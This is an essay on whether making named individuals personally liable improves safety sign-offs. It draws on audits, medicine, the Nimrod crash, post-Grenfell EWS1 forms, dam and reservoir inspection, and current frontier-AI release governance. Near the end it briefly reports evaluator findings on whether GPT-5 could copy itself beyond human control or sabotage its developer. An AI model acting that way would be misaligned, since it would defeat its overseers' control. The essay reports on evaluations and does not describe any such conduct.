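In 2009 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), proposed that audit partners sign reports in their own names. It argued that "the act of signing itself" has a psychological effect. The large accounting firms replied that their partners already felt accountable and that a signature would expose them to more lawsuits. After six years of argument, the PCAOB settled on a compromise, Rule 3211. The partner still signs only the firm's name, but for reports issued from 31 January 2017, the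 firm identifies the partner on a separate form, which it may file up to 35 days after the report.

Cunningham, Li (who also co-wrote the British study) and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied the first five months of the new rule. Their sample contained 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure, each observed once before the rule and once after it. A simple before-and-after comparison seemed to show that abnormal accruals fell and misstatements became less likely, though audit fees rose and auditors' opinions on internal controls looked less accurate.

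These changes might have happened without the rule, so the researchers made comparisons with companies it should not have affected. Some had already been naming their lead auditors at shareholder meetings and publishing the recordings or transcripts. Others had received their audit reports shortly before the rule took effect. For example, if abnormal accruals fell by 3 points at companies whose auditors were newly named and by 2 points in a comparison group, the researchers would attribute only 1 point of the fall to the rule.

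On this stricter test, eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose by about 4 percent relative to the companies that had already named their auditors, but not relative to the other group. There were also some signs of lower abnormal accruals where a client had weak internal controls or a high risk of being sued.

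Although a small study can miss a real effect, this one was precise enough to show that any effect of naming American partners on abnormal accruals was probably much smaller than the one reported in Britain. Measured against the early disclosers, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The British estimate was a fall of 0.041, more than twice the largest improvement in that range.

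Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations. American partners already faced private lawsuits and PCAOB sanctions, so being named may have added little pressure. The American rule also did not require partners to sign, and if signing is what makes people more careful, adding a name to a form would not have the same effect.

A study of Dutch audits casts doubt on the second explanation. The Netherlands had no tradition of personal signatures before it began to require them. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared Dutch audits from before and after the change, and compared both with British audits from a period when Britain had not made the same change. It found no substantial difference in quality. Dutch partners did sign, and the Netherlands is much less litigious than the United States, so both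 explanations imply that quality should have improved there.

A well-known 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. The same researchers and two others failed to replicate this in larger experiments published in 2020. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after outside investigators found fabricated data in one of its experiments.

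### Did the effect take longer to appear?

Naming auditors could take years to have an effect, because the public first has to build up a record of each partner's work. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (Daniel Aobdia, Vincent Castellani and Paul Richardson, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) looks for an effect on share prices when a company announces errors in its past accounts. Companies with the same lead auditor had returns 0.86 percentage points lower than other companies affected by the announcement, and the gap was wider when the errors were more serious. Investors therefore use the names, which gives partners a reason to protect their reputations. The study does not show that partners responded by doing better audits.

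Longer studies of audit quality are not much more encouraging. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021) covers up to three years before and after the American rule, and its abstract reports a general improvement. But its comparison with British companies could not rule out that the rule had made no difference. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found higher quality and higher fees in the rule's first year. But they used the before-and-after method, whose results mostly disappeared when Cunningham and colleagues added comparison groups.

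The closest evidence on refusals concerns going-concern warnings, in which an auditor says there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business. Abbott, Boland and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting*, found that auditors issued more of these warnings once the public could identify who the auditors were, but more of the warnings were false alarms. A false alarm can harm a company, since banks may stop lending to it if its auditor doubts its survival.

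This result may not be reliable, because an earlier draft by Abbott and colleagues, based on 1,984 yearly observations of financially distressed companies, found the opposite. In that draft, auditors at the four largest firms issued fewer warnings after the rule, and auditors missed fewer bankruptcies. Since the finding reversed between the draft and the published paper, it probably depends heavily on the choice of sample and statistical model.

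Naming people can also change who does the work. Deng, Kim and Ye show in a theoretical model that an audit firm might match partners with less suitable clients to keep rival employers from identifying its best partners. This would lower the quality of some audits even if every partner tried harder.

The British study is the best evidence that personal signatures improve judgement, but studies in two other countries have not confirmed its finding. It is reasonable to expect a modest effect where individuals face little other scrutiny, and hardly any where they already face a lot. The evidence that personal signatures make audits cost more is also mixed.

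### What accountability does to judgement

Psychologists have tested accountability more directly by comparing volunteers who are told they will have to justify their judgements with volunteers who expect no questions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. Before forming an opinion, people need to know that they will have to justify it. They should not know what their audience wants to hear, and the audience should be well informed, interested in both accuracy and how they reached the judgement, and entitled to ask about it.

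Under other conditions accountability can make judgement worse. People who know their audience's opinion tend to move towards it. People who have already stated a view tend to put their extra effort into defending it. Accountability can also make people pay more attention to irrelevant details, because they are afraid of leaving something out.

Many signatories don't work under the conditions that improved judgement in the laboratory. An engineer whose employer has promised a customer a delivery date knows which answer the managers would prefer, as Boeing's authorised representatives did. An assessor who joins at the start of a project may have approved dozens of small decisions by the time the final certificate is ready, and refusing to sign it would mean admitting that some were wrong. A signatory who answers to a regulator with no stake in the launch is closer to the laboratory conditions.

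Accountability can also affect calibration, which is how well people's stated confidence matches their accuracy. When a well-calibrated engineer makes claims with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent of them turn out to be true. In an experiment by Tetlock and Kim (1987), volunteers read some of a stranger's answers to a personality test, predicted the other answers, and said how confident they were. Those who knew from the start that they would have to explain their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident. Telling people only after they had read the answers did not produce the same benefit.

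It also matters what people have to answer for. Under process accountability, an evaluator asks how they reached a judgement, while under outcome accountability, the evaluator asks only whether they were right. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people who expected questions about their procedure were better calibrated than people who expected to be judged on results. One plausible reason is that people can improve their procedure immediately, while a threat about the outcome adds stress but no guidance on what to change.

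A larger and longer experiment partly contradicts this. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament on world events. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. But process accountability led forecasters to share knowledge that helped others. Combining the two kept some of the advantages of each.

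These experiments probably conflict less than they seem to. Forecasters in a tournament make many predictions and soon find out which were wrong, so those judged on outcomes can learn from their mistakes, while people in a one-hour experiment usually can't. People who sign safety claims about catastrophic risks are in much the same position as those in the one-hour experiment, since they may never see an outcome that would show they were wrong.

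Legal liability for a safety claim combines accountability for process with accountability for outcomes. Courts in negligence cases mostly examine process, but usually only after something has gone wrong. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), volunteers rated the same medical decision as worse when they learned that the patient had died. A signatory who understands this may prepare for hostile scrutiny after an accident, which is different from trying to find out whether the system is safe.

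### Do doctors who can be sued take more care?

Doctors who fear a lawsuit may look more carefully for the right diagnosis. They may also practise defensive medicine, ordering tests and procedures mainly to have an answer if a patient sues. Doctors do more in both cases, so telling the two apart means checking whether patients do better.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied how liability affects medical care in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019). In the years they studied, American service members could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their spouses and children could. Anyone could sue over treatment in a civilian hospital. They also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. They found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care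 by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

On that estimate, a hospital that spends $10,000 on a patient who cannot sue would spend roughly $10,500 on a similar patient who can, and the extra $500 would buy no detectable improvement in health. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. They could have missed small benefits, and their patients were mostly young and healthy. Kessler and McClellan (1996) had earlier found a similar result among elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that passed laws directly limiting malpractice liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 percent without a substantial change in deaths or complications.

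Lawsuits do seem to prevent some injuries. Zabinski and Black (2022) examined five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, and found that preventable injuries in hospitals generally rose afterwards relative to states without new caps. These injuries included infections and surgical mishaps, which hospitals often know how to prevent. By contrast, the extra spending that Frakes and Gruber found was spread over all kinds of care, including cases where another scan might tell the doctor nothing new.

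Both results could therefore be right. Liability may improve care when people know which precautions work but skip them because they're tired or rushed, and may produce mostly waste when nobody knows what would help. Someone signing for a new technology will face many decisions where the right precaution is unknown. They could add another round of tests, hire a consultant or fill the report with caveats, all of which would look good in court but wouldn't necessarily make the system safer.

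### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a British military aircraft shows that even several layers of sign-off may not lead anyone to check. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, later said in a speech that the fire started when fuel leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

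His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined at length the aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up between 2001 and 2005. BAE, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and the ministry's team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

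The safety case should have found the danger. The design flaws had been in the Nimrod for decades, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured on another aircraft in the fleet. The inquiry called the rupture a missed "wake up call". But most of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years of service, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and another 30 percent "Unclassified", but gave its customer the impression at handover meetings that it had finished the job. It had also misjudged the fire hazard that later destroyed XV230. QinetiQ's staff were supposed to check this work, but they sent a poorly briefed representative to a critical meeting, asked no searching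 questions, and endorsed the safety case without reading BAE's reports.

The ministry's sign-off was no better, because the RAF officer who approved the safety case had "failed to check carefully", in words quoted by the London Review of Books. Each party had some reason to rely on another's checks. BAE knew an independent adviser would look at its work, QinetiQ assumed that BAE had done it properly, and the ministry could cite both. Adding another signatory might have made each of the others feel less responsible.

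According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, Haddon-Cave publicly named and criticised ten people. Three were BAE managers, including its chief airworthiness engineer, and two were managers at QinetiQ. The other five came from the Ministry of Defence: the leader of the Nimrod project team, two of his colleagues, and two retired senior officers who had run defence logistics during years of cost-cutting. An inquiry of this kind could harm a person's reputation, but it had no power to award damages or revoke a licence.

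The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to his December statement (Haddon-Cave, 2009). It agreed to create an independent military airworthiness authority under a senior officer, change how the armed forces wrote safety cases, and introduce "Duty Holders", named officers personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft under their command. QinetiQ commissioned a review from Sir Robert Nelson, a retired judge, and created a group safety director post on his recommendation, GovConWire (2010) reported.

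The inquiry also proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases", whose writers would start by looking for dangers rather than trying to prove the aircraft safe. The principles listed in Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* include keeping Risk Cases succinct and light on documents, and having the people who operate the aircraft write them. A short document would at least make it harder for a signatory to claim they had no time to read it.

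Haddon-Cave therefore wanted more personal responsibility, combined with an independent regulator and documents that people could understand. Because these changes were introduced together, later accident figures cannot show how much the named Duty Holders contributed. A crash inquiry also does not reveal how often a signatory for another aircraft read the reports and stopped a dangerous flight.

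### Learning when failures are rare

Auditors and doctors regularly find out that they were wrong, though not always quickly. In the data used by Cunningham and colleagues, an average of 786 days passed between the start of a misstated period and the company's announcement of the error. Even delays like this may matter, because in a laboratory market run by Brian Mayhew (2001), described in a draft by Abbott and colleagues, auditors put less effort into building a good reputation when the rewards for it took longer to arrive.

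Catastrophic failures give far less feedback. Suppose two engineers each sign 20 safety claims a year for 30 years, or 600 in total. When the careful one signs, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system will fail disastrously. For the careless one, the chance is 2 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that each engineer retires without a disaster is:

Careful engineer: 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 55 percent

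Careless engineer: 0.998⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 30 percent

The careless engineer can be expected to cause twice as many disasters, but still has an almost one in three chance of a perfect record, while the careful one's chance is only slightly better than even. Neither the engineers nor their employers could confidently tell from these records who was better at the job. Someone who signs for frontier AI models might make a few dozen such judgements in a career, about systems that differ more from one another than bridges do.

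Refusals are even harder to learn from. When an auditor warns that a company may fail, everyone can see a year later whether it survived, but if an expert persuades a developer not to release a model, nobody finds out what the model would have done. The developer can see the revenue it lost, while the expert can't show that the refusal prevented any harm. An employer may therefore be unable to tell a signatory who refuses too often from one who refuses at the right times, which weakens the reputational reward for good judgement that the audit rules were meant to create.

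Reviewers can still judge, before anything fails, how a signatory worked. They can ask which evidence the signatory examined, what would have made them refuse to sign, and whether anyone tried to prove the claim wrong. In 2004, for example, someone could have asked QinetiQ's staff which of BAE's reports they had read.

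## Who accepts the role when liability is personal?

Personal liability can improve a safety judgement only if someone competent still agrees to make it. Experts can usually decline. An engineer who dislikes the risk of certifying dams, for example, can design car parks instead. Those who keep certifying dams may be the best in the field or just the least worried about the risk.

### The price of a signature

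An expert who cares only about money will accept the job if:

fee > cost of the work + expected uninsured loss + value of the alternative job

The cost of the work includes staff, tests and insurance premiums. The expected uninsured loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by the amount the expert would personally pay. The value of the alternative job is the profit the expert could make on other work in the same time.

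Suppose two engineers bid to certify the same structure. Each would spend $15,000 on the work and could make $10,000 elsewhere. Each has $2 million to lose and no insurance. The cautious engineer puts the chance of a ruinous claim at 1 percent, and the confident one puts it at 0.1 percent.

| | Cautious engineer | Confident engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Expected uninsured loss | $20,000 | $2,000 |
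| Value of the alternative job | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Lowest acceptable fee | $45,000 | $27,000 |

The confident engineer can bid up to $18,000 less, purely because of a different opinion about the risk.

Most people would want more than $20,000 to accept a 1 percent chance of losing their house and savings, so engineers may ask for more than the formula suggests. An engineer with only $100,000 to lose may ask for just $1,000 to take the same risk, so a low bid can also come from someone who could not pay for the harm.

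### Skill or overconfidence?

The confident engineer may be right. Perhaps she has inspected fifty similar structures and knows where they crack, so her real risk is 0.1 percent and the client gets the safer engineer for less money. But if her real risk is 1 percent, she has accepted $27,000 for a job that should have cost at least $45,000, and the client has hired the engineer who was less aware of the danger.

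Competition can favour overconfidence even when the experts are right on average. Suppose five equally skilled engineers each face a true risk of 0.5 percent, and they estimate it at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 percent. The average is right, but the engineer who guessed 0.1 percent wins the job by asking $2,000 to take on an expected loss of $10,000. With more bidders, the lowest guess tends to be further from the truth. Economists call this the winner's curse, after oil companies that won drilling rights by overestimating how much oil was there.

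Careful work also costs money. If $10,000 of tests would cut an engineer's risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the tests save $18,000 in expected losses, and a careful engineer can underbid a careless one who knows the risk. If the tests cost $25,000, the careful engineer has to charge more. In either case, an engineer who skips the tests and wrongly believes the risk is 0.1 percent can underbid both of them.

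Personal liability therefore selects for skill when bidders differ in ability and can estimate their own risk fairly well, but for overconfidence when they are about equally able and their estimates differ.

Clients and regulators have a few ways to tell the two apart. An examination or interview can remove incompetent candidates before anyone bids, though it may not catch a competent engineer who is too sure of herself. A record without disasters reveals little when disasters are rare. A record of smaller errors, such as how often other engineers found mistakes in someone's calculations, is more useful.

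Insurers can help too. If a policy covers the full $2 million, the premium replaces the engineer's own guess about the risk. An insurer that puts both engineers' risk at 1 percent will charge each of them at least $20,000, and the confident one loses her advantage. If the insurer has evidence that she really is safer, it can charge her less, and she wins the job because she is safer. This works only if insurers are willing to cover the work and have enough data to tell safer engineers from riskier ones.

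### Fire assessments after Grenfell

In June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. Mortgage lenders then wanted to know whether other blocks of flats had dangerous walls. To help lenders value flats, their associations and the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) developed the EWS1 form, on which a qualified assessor records whether a building's external wall is likely to need work because of fire risk. The form is not a legal requirement or a life safety assessment, according to *Professional indemnity insurance scheme launched for EWS1 assessors* (2022), a notice from the FIA, a fire industry trade body.

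Few professions could provide people to sign. For high-risk residential buildings above 18 metres, RICS expects an engineer with recognised fire expertise to make the overall assessment. Surveyors who have completed the RICS training course may inspect the wall for the engineer.

Many qualified EWS1 assessors could not get insurance. Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised the government on its response, describes a "significant shortage" of insurers willing to cover this work. Without an EWS1 form, flat owners could not satisfy lenders, and some could not move or remortgage for years, according to CIR Magazine's *New PI scheme for EWS1 assessors goes live*.

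The formula shows why an exclusion in an insurance policy could stop the work. For an assessor with a 1 percent chance of a £2 million claim, the expected loss would be £100 if the insurer pays everything above the first £10,000, but £20,000 if the insurer excludes fire safety work. A fee that was attractive before the exclusion would no longer cover the risk, even though the wall and the assessor's skill are the same.

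The government announced a state-backed insurance scheme on 10 February 2021 but did not launch it until 26 September 2022. The government let a private insurer sell the policies and agreed to bear all the losses itself, which meant accepting an unlimited liability, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022). Government actuaries expected losses of about £100 million.

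To control quality, the scheme limited cover to accredited professionals, and auditors checked completed assessments against the official method for appraising external walls. In early 2023 the government considered admitting qualified members of more professional bodies, according to the structural engineers' institution (IStructE, 2023).

RICS expected the scheme to run for five years, but the government closed it on 30 October 2023, after 13 months. By then, according to MHCLG's *EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance Scheme* (2025), a report to Parliament by the housing ministry, assessors could buy broader cover at competitive prices on the open market. The scheme had sold fewer policies than expected, which limited its possible losses to £70 million. But each policy lasts 15 years, so claims are possible until 2038.

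It is hard to credit the scheme with much of the recovery. Few assessors bought the policies, lenders were also becoming less reliant on the form, and the ministry's report does not give the number of assessors who resumed work because of the scheme. The ministry says government action helped to get the market moving. That may be true, since private insurers may have returned partly because the state had shown it would step in.

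Most of this shortage was harmful. When no assessor had looked at a wall, a missing form was no evidence about its fire risk. Residents were no safer, because they still lived behind the same wall, and they could not sell their homes.

Fear of liability can also change what assessors write. A frightened assessor may sign but recommend replacing cladding that is safe enough, at someone else's expense. RICS said the insurance was meant to give assessors the confidence to make "proportionate" surveys.

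### Brazilian dams without a declaration

In Brazil, a tailings dam without a signed stability declaration must stop operating and automatically goes to the first of three emergency levels, according to Itabira Online, a local news site in Minas Gerais.

The first deadline for dam stability declarations after the Brumadinho collapse was 31 March 2019. The national mining agency then shut down 56 dams in eight states, according to O Eco's *Agência Nacional de Mineração interdita 56 barragens*. The owners had declared that 17 of these dams were not stable and had submitted nothing for the other 39.

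The 17 negative declarations were useful refusals because someone had examined each dam and put an unwelcome conclusion in writing, and the agency acted on it. The 39 missing declarations are harder to interpret. An auditor may have found a dam unsafe and declined to sign, or may have thought it safe but feared prosecution. Some owners may not have had the necessary data, or may never have hired an auditor.

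Vale's account suggests that the signatories had become more cautious. The company told shareholders that losing declarations did not worsen its dams' safety factor, Brasil de Fato reports. Vale had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a dam does not usually weaken much in six months. If auditors approved a dam in September 2018 and rejected it in March 2019, their knowledge or standards had most likely changed. The stricter judgement could still have been correct, since the Brumadinho dam had a positive declaration when it collapsed.

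There was no general refusal to sign. Vale said it had renewed 80 declarations, while O Eco counted 18 Vale dams among the 56. If auditors had panicked, Vale would probably have renewed fewer declarations.

The regulator's figures from a year later also suggest lasting problems at particular dams. In March 2020, 47 of 431 dams had no declaration of stability, according to the mining agency (ANM, 2020). Of these, 34 had also lacked one in September 2019, 12 had lost theirs since then, and one was newly registered. Lasting fear among auditors could explain some of this, but so could the years it can take to reinforce a dam. Itabira Online reports that 421 dams, or 92 percent of those assessed, met the minimum safety levels in the second half of 2025. That leaves roughly 37 that did not.

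Unsafe dams and more cautious signatories were therefore probably both causes in 2019. Auditors judged at least 17 dams unstable, and some of the other 39 may have been sound. Temporarily shutting down a sound dam costs money, but wrongly certifying a dam like Brumadinho's can kill hundreds of people, so it makes sense for auditors to refuse to certify some dams that would have held.

### How much a refusal reveals

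The value of a refusal as a warning depends on how often experts also refuse when nothing is wrong. Suppose a country has 1,000 dams, of which 100 are unsafe. Auditors refuse to certify 90 of the unsafe dams and 45 of the 900 safe ones. Two-thirds of the refusals (90 out of 135) are then for unsafe dams, so a regulator should take every refusal seriously.

Now suppose that fear of prison leads the same auditors to refuse 540 of the safe dams. They still refuse the same 90 unsafe ones, but only one refusal in seven (90 out of 630) is for an unsafe dam. The regulator gets many more warnings and is less able to tell which ones matter.

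A refusal is more useful when it comes with a reason. Auditors and designers could not reach a firm conclusion about the stability of Emicon's B1-A dam, near Brumadinho, because the ground had not been investigated enough. The mining agency raised the dam's emergency level from 1 to 2, and the local authority began telling residents in the danger zone about evacuation, according to Itabira Online. The authorities learned what information was missing and who was at risk, although nobody had shown that the dam would fail.

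A client who is refused approval, or expects to be, can also hire someone else. At Brumadinho, Vale replaced its auditor with TÜV SÜD, according to Brasil de Fato. One of TÜV SÜD's engineers told police he had felt pressure from a Vale executive to approve the dam even though he had identified problems. A researcher quoted by the outlet argues that mining companies' ability to change auditors easily creates a conflict of interest, which persists after the disaster.

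Even good auditors offer limited protection against a client who keeps asking. Suppose that each auditor has only a 10 percent chance of wrongly certifying an unsafe dam, and that their errors are independent. If the owner can approach five of them, the chance that at least one will sign is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

If auditors had to tell the regulator whenever they refused to sign off on a dam, the owner could not present a fifth auditor's opinion as the first. But auditors might then avoid doubtful dams altogether, so the duty should also cover audits they leave unfinished.

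### The engineers who inspect British reservoirs

A high-risk reservoir in England must have a supervising engineer, who visits at least once a year. An inspecting engineer must examine it at least every ten years, and can order the owner to carry out safety work by a deadline. Only members of official panels may do these jobs. Ministers appoint panel members for five years at a time, after practising panel engineers have assessed their competence.

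This screening makes it harder for an overconfident amateur to win work with a low bid, but it also limits the supply of engineers. According to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *The future supply of panel engineers* (2022), the number of supervising engineers fell from 160 in 2010 to 134 in 2022. Membership of the All Reservoirs Panel, whose engineers can inspect any reservoir, fell from 42 to 33, after a low of 29 in 2018. David Balmforth, who reviewed reservoir safety for the government, thought the country needed about 40 for inspections alone.

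Panel engineers are also fairly old. *The Future for Panel Engineers* estimated that, around 2010, their average age was 55 on the All Reservoirs Panel and 52 on the supervising panel. In the Institution's 2022 survey, seven of the 21 All Reservoirs members who replied planned to step down within five years. At that rate, the whole panel would lose about 11 members and gain about ten successful applicants to replace them. Recruitment remains slow, and the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Reservoirs Committee Public Minutes* (2026) for February list five new applications to the supervising panel and two to the All Reservoirs Panel.

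Liability seems to be a secondary reason for these numbers. Of the All Reservoirs members asked why they might leave, 27 percent said they planned to retire and 13 percent, only two or three people, mentioned rising insurance premiums. Of the supervising engineers who did not plan to apply for the higher panel, 44 percent worked for a reservoir owner and did not want to change employer, and 38 percent needed more qualifications or experience. Liability was not among the answers they could choose, so the survey may have understated that concern.

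Liability matters more to the firms that employ the engineers. Several consultancies told the Institution that they could not or would not work for some small owners because of low fees, the risk of not being paid, liability, insurance and the cost of taking on a new client. One large firm said it often rejected new jobs worth less than £25,000. Some engineers' insurance premiums had more than doubled, and one small or medium-sized business was spending almost 10 percent of its turnover on cover.

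Fees left little margin to cover any of this. One consultant estimated that a firm needed 133 commissions to recover the cost of training a supervising engineer, about £10,000 to £15,000, which implies a margin of roughly £75 to £113 per commission. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an uninsured £1 million claim has an expected cost of £100, which would take up most or all of that margin. Even a very small risk of liability can therefore deter a firm when its margin is this low.

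The insurers may not have been pricing dam risks accurately either. Insurers told some engineers that they had become more reluctant to cover any building or engineering work because of the Grenfell fire. A careful dam inspector's premium could therefore rise because of tower-block cladding, a risk unrelated to dams. The Institution suggested collecting data that would let insurers assess dams separately.

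Engineers who inspect reservoirs also order safety work more often than they used to. In August 2019, heavy rain damaged the spillway at Toddbrook reservoir in Derbyshire, and about 1,500 people had to leave their homes. Engineers ordered safety work after 10 percent of inspections in 2018 and 49 percent in 2021. England's dams had not become five times more dangerous in three years, so engineers had ordered either too little work before Toddbrook or too much afterwards. The figure was still 51 percent in 2023 and 2024, according to the Environment Agency's *Biennial report on reservoir safety* (2025). This suggests a lasting change of standards rather than a brief panic, though it doesn't prove that the new standard is right.

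Defra's *Reservoir safety reform programme update* (2023) said that there were enough engineers for the time being but that demand was growing. The number of reservoirs without a required supervising engineer rose from two at the start of 2023 to 29 at the end of 2024. That is less than 2 percent of high-risk reservoirs, and some owners may simply have failed to appoint anyone. But the gap is harmful because a reservoir still holds water when no engineer is supervising it, whereas a Brazilian mine without a declaration has to stop work.

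### Caps, insurance and narrower promises

A liability cap makes overconfidence less useful in winning work, but it also weakens the incentive to take care. If a contract caps the two engineers' exposure at $200,000 instead of $2 million, the cautious one must charge $2,000 to cover the risk and the confident one $200. The confident engineer's price advantage falls from $18,000 to $1,800. But a $10,000 programme of tests that used to save $18,000 in expected losses would now save only $1,800. A cap agreed with a dam's owner also doesn't bind people who live downstream.

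When an employer agrees to pay for its staff's mistakes, the individual is better protected, but the firm decides whether the fee is worth the risk. Reservoir engineers at large consultancies are in roughly this position. Half of the 33 All Reservoirs members worked for three firms, so those firms' commercial decisions matter a great deal. A farmer with one small reservoir may be unable to hire an engineer who was personally willing to take the job. The 51 supervising engineers who worked for reservoir owners were also unavailable to other owners.

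Pooled or public insurance can help when private insurers leave the market. The Institution suggested a collective scheme for reservoir engineers, similar to the National Health Service's, if premiums began to seriously restrict the supply of engineers. A pool that charges everyone the same makes careful engineers subsidise careless ones, so it needs some other way to control quality. The reservoir panels already do this through their entry requirements. The Environment Agency also reviewed 240 engineers' reports in 2023 and 2024, covering every supervising and All Reservoirs engineer, and says their quality improved significantly.

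Progress on insurance for reservoir engineers has been slow. In July 2025 the Panel Engineers Committee (2025), which represents them, said work on small owners' access and on talks with insurers was only beginning. Under its *Standard Contract for Goods and/or Services* (2025), the Environment Agency then hired the Institution to carry out its own recommendations by the end of 2026. According to the agency's *British Dam Society (BDS) Conference at Keele University* (2026), liability was among the topics at a workshop with engineers that September. By then the agency had postponed its public consultation on the wider reforms until later in the year.

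A narrower statement can reduce the chance of a successful claim, because the expert promises less. But insurers refused to cover the people who signed the EWS1 form, even though it was narrow and did not judge whether residents were safe. Lenders required the form for a mortgage, so a mistake could still cost somebody a great deal of money.

Narrow wording works better when experts can also report bad news. If the only option on a form is "stable", an auditor with too little data must either overstate the evidence or leave the form blank. The regulator then can't tell whether the dam is cracked or the auditor's insurance has lapsed. Adding the options "not stable" and "not enough evidence", with space for reasons, would let the regulator distinguish a dangerous dam from a shortage of people willing to sign.

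## Who signs for the safety of frontier AI now?

As of December 2026, the main American and EU rules on frontier AI do not require any named person to certify that a model is safe. Senior officers decide whether to release a model, and the company publishes its reasons in its own name. Outside evaluators report what they tested and warn readers not to take the results as proof of safety. From 2028, Illinois will require a lead auditor to sign an annual report on each large developer, but the auditor will certify whether the company followed the law and its own policy.

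### Who approves a release inside the company

The leading developers each publish a policy describing how they test models for dangerous capabilities and who decides what to do about the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

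The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) leaves approval of a model's safety case to the company's governance bodies and does not name an officer who must agree.

Companies revise these policies often, so the details of these roles may have changed. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 with one built around regular risk reports, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

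The public mostly sees the result in a system card, a report on a new model's tests and safeguards that the developer issues with the model. System cards normally carry the company's name. Some also credit the staff who worked on them, but readers can't tell from these credits which claims each person checked, and the credits aren't an invitation to rely on that person's judgement. Outsiders can often work out who approved a release, but they can't read that person's own statement of what risk they accepted and why.

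California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in system cards. The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer pays the fine, not the officer who approved the release.

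### What outside evaluators put their name to

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, by copying itself and operating outside human control, or by sabotaging its developer's work. This is a professional opinion about safety, more direct than most evaluators give, and METR issued it in the organisation's name.

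METR acknowledged in the report that it had relied partly on information from OpenAI that it could not check, and that its conclusion did not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. METR had also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR said this was because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The arrangement is still awkward for an independent assessor; British highway authorities, by comparison, do not let a bridge's designer and checker exchange calculation sheets.

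The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it relies on developers for early access to models but not for money. In November 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it published a joint report with its American counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards resisted misuse. They called the findings preliminary and warned that more time and resources could have changed the conclusions. The UK institute has said since its launch that it does not aim to designate any system as safe. It is not a regulator, so it cannot stop a release.

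These are mostly factual statements, like the record of a load test on a bridge, and the institutes leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The disclaimers also offer evaluators legal protection, as the bank's did in *Hedley Byrne*, though they would be less effective against claims for physical injury. For now, an evaluator whose assessment is wrong mainly risks its reputation and its access to the next model.

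### California's perjury clause

SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 to regulate developers of the largest AI models, came much closer to the engineer's seal. Early versions would have required a developer that believed its model could not have certain hazardous capabilities to certify this to the state under penalty of perjury and explain the basis for its belief. Developers of other covered models would have had to certify each year, also under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign.

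Perjury in California means deliberately stating as true something important that one knows is false. An executive who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed perjury, however bad the consequences. Critics in the technology industry nevertheless warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software.

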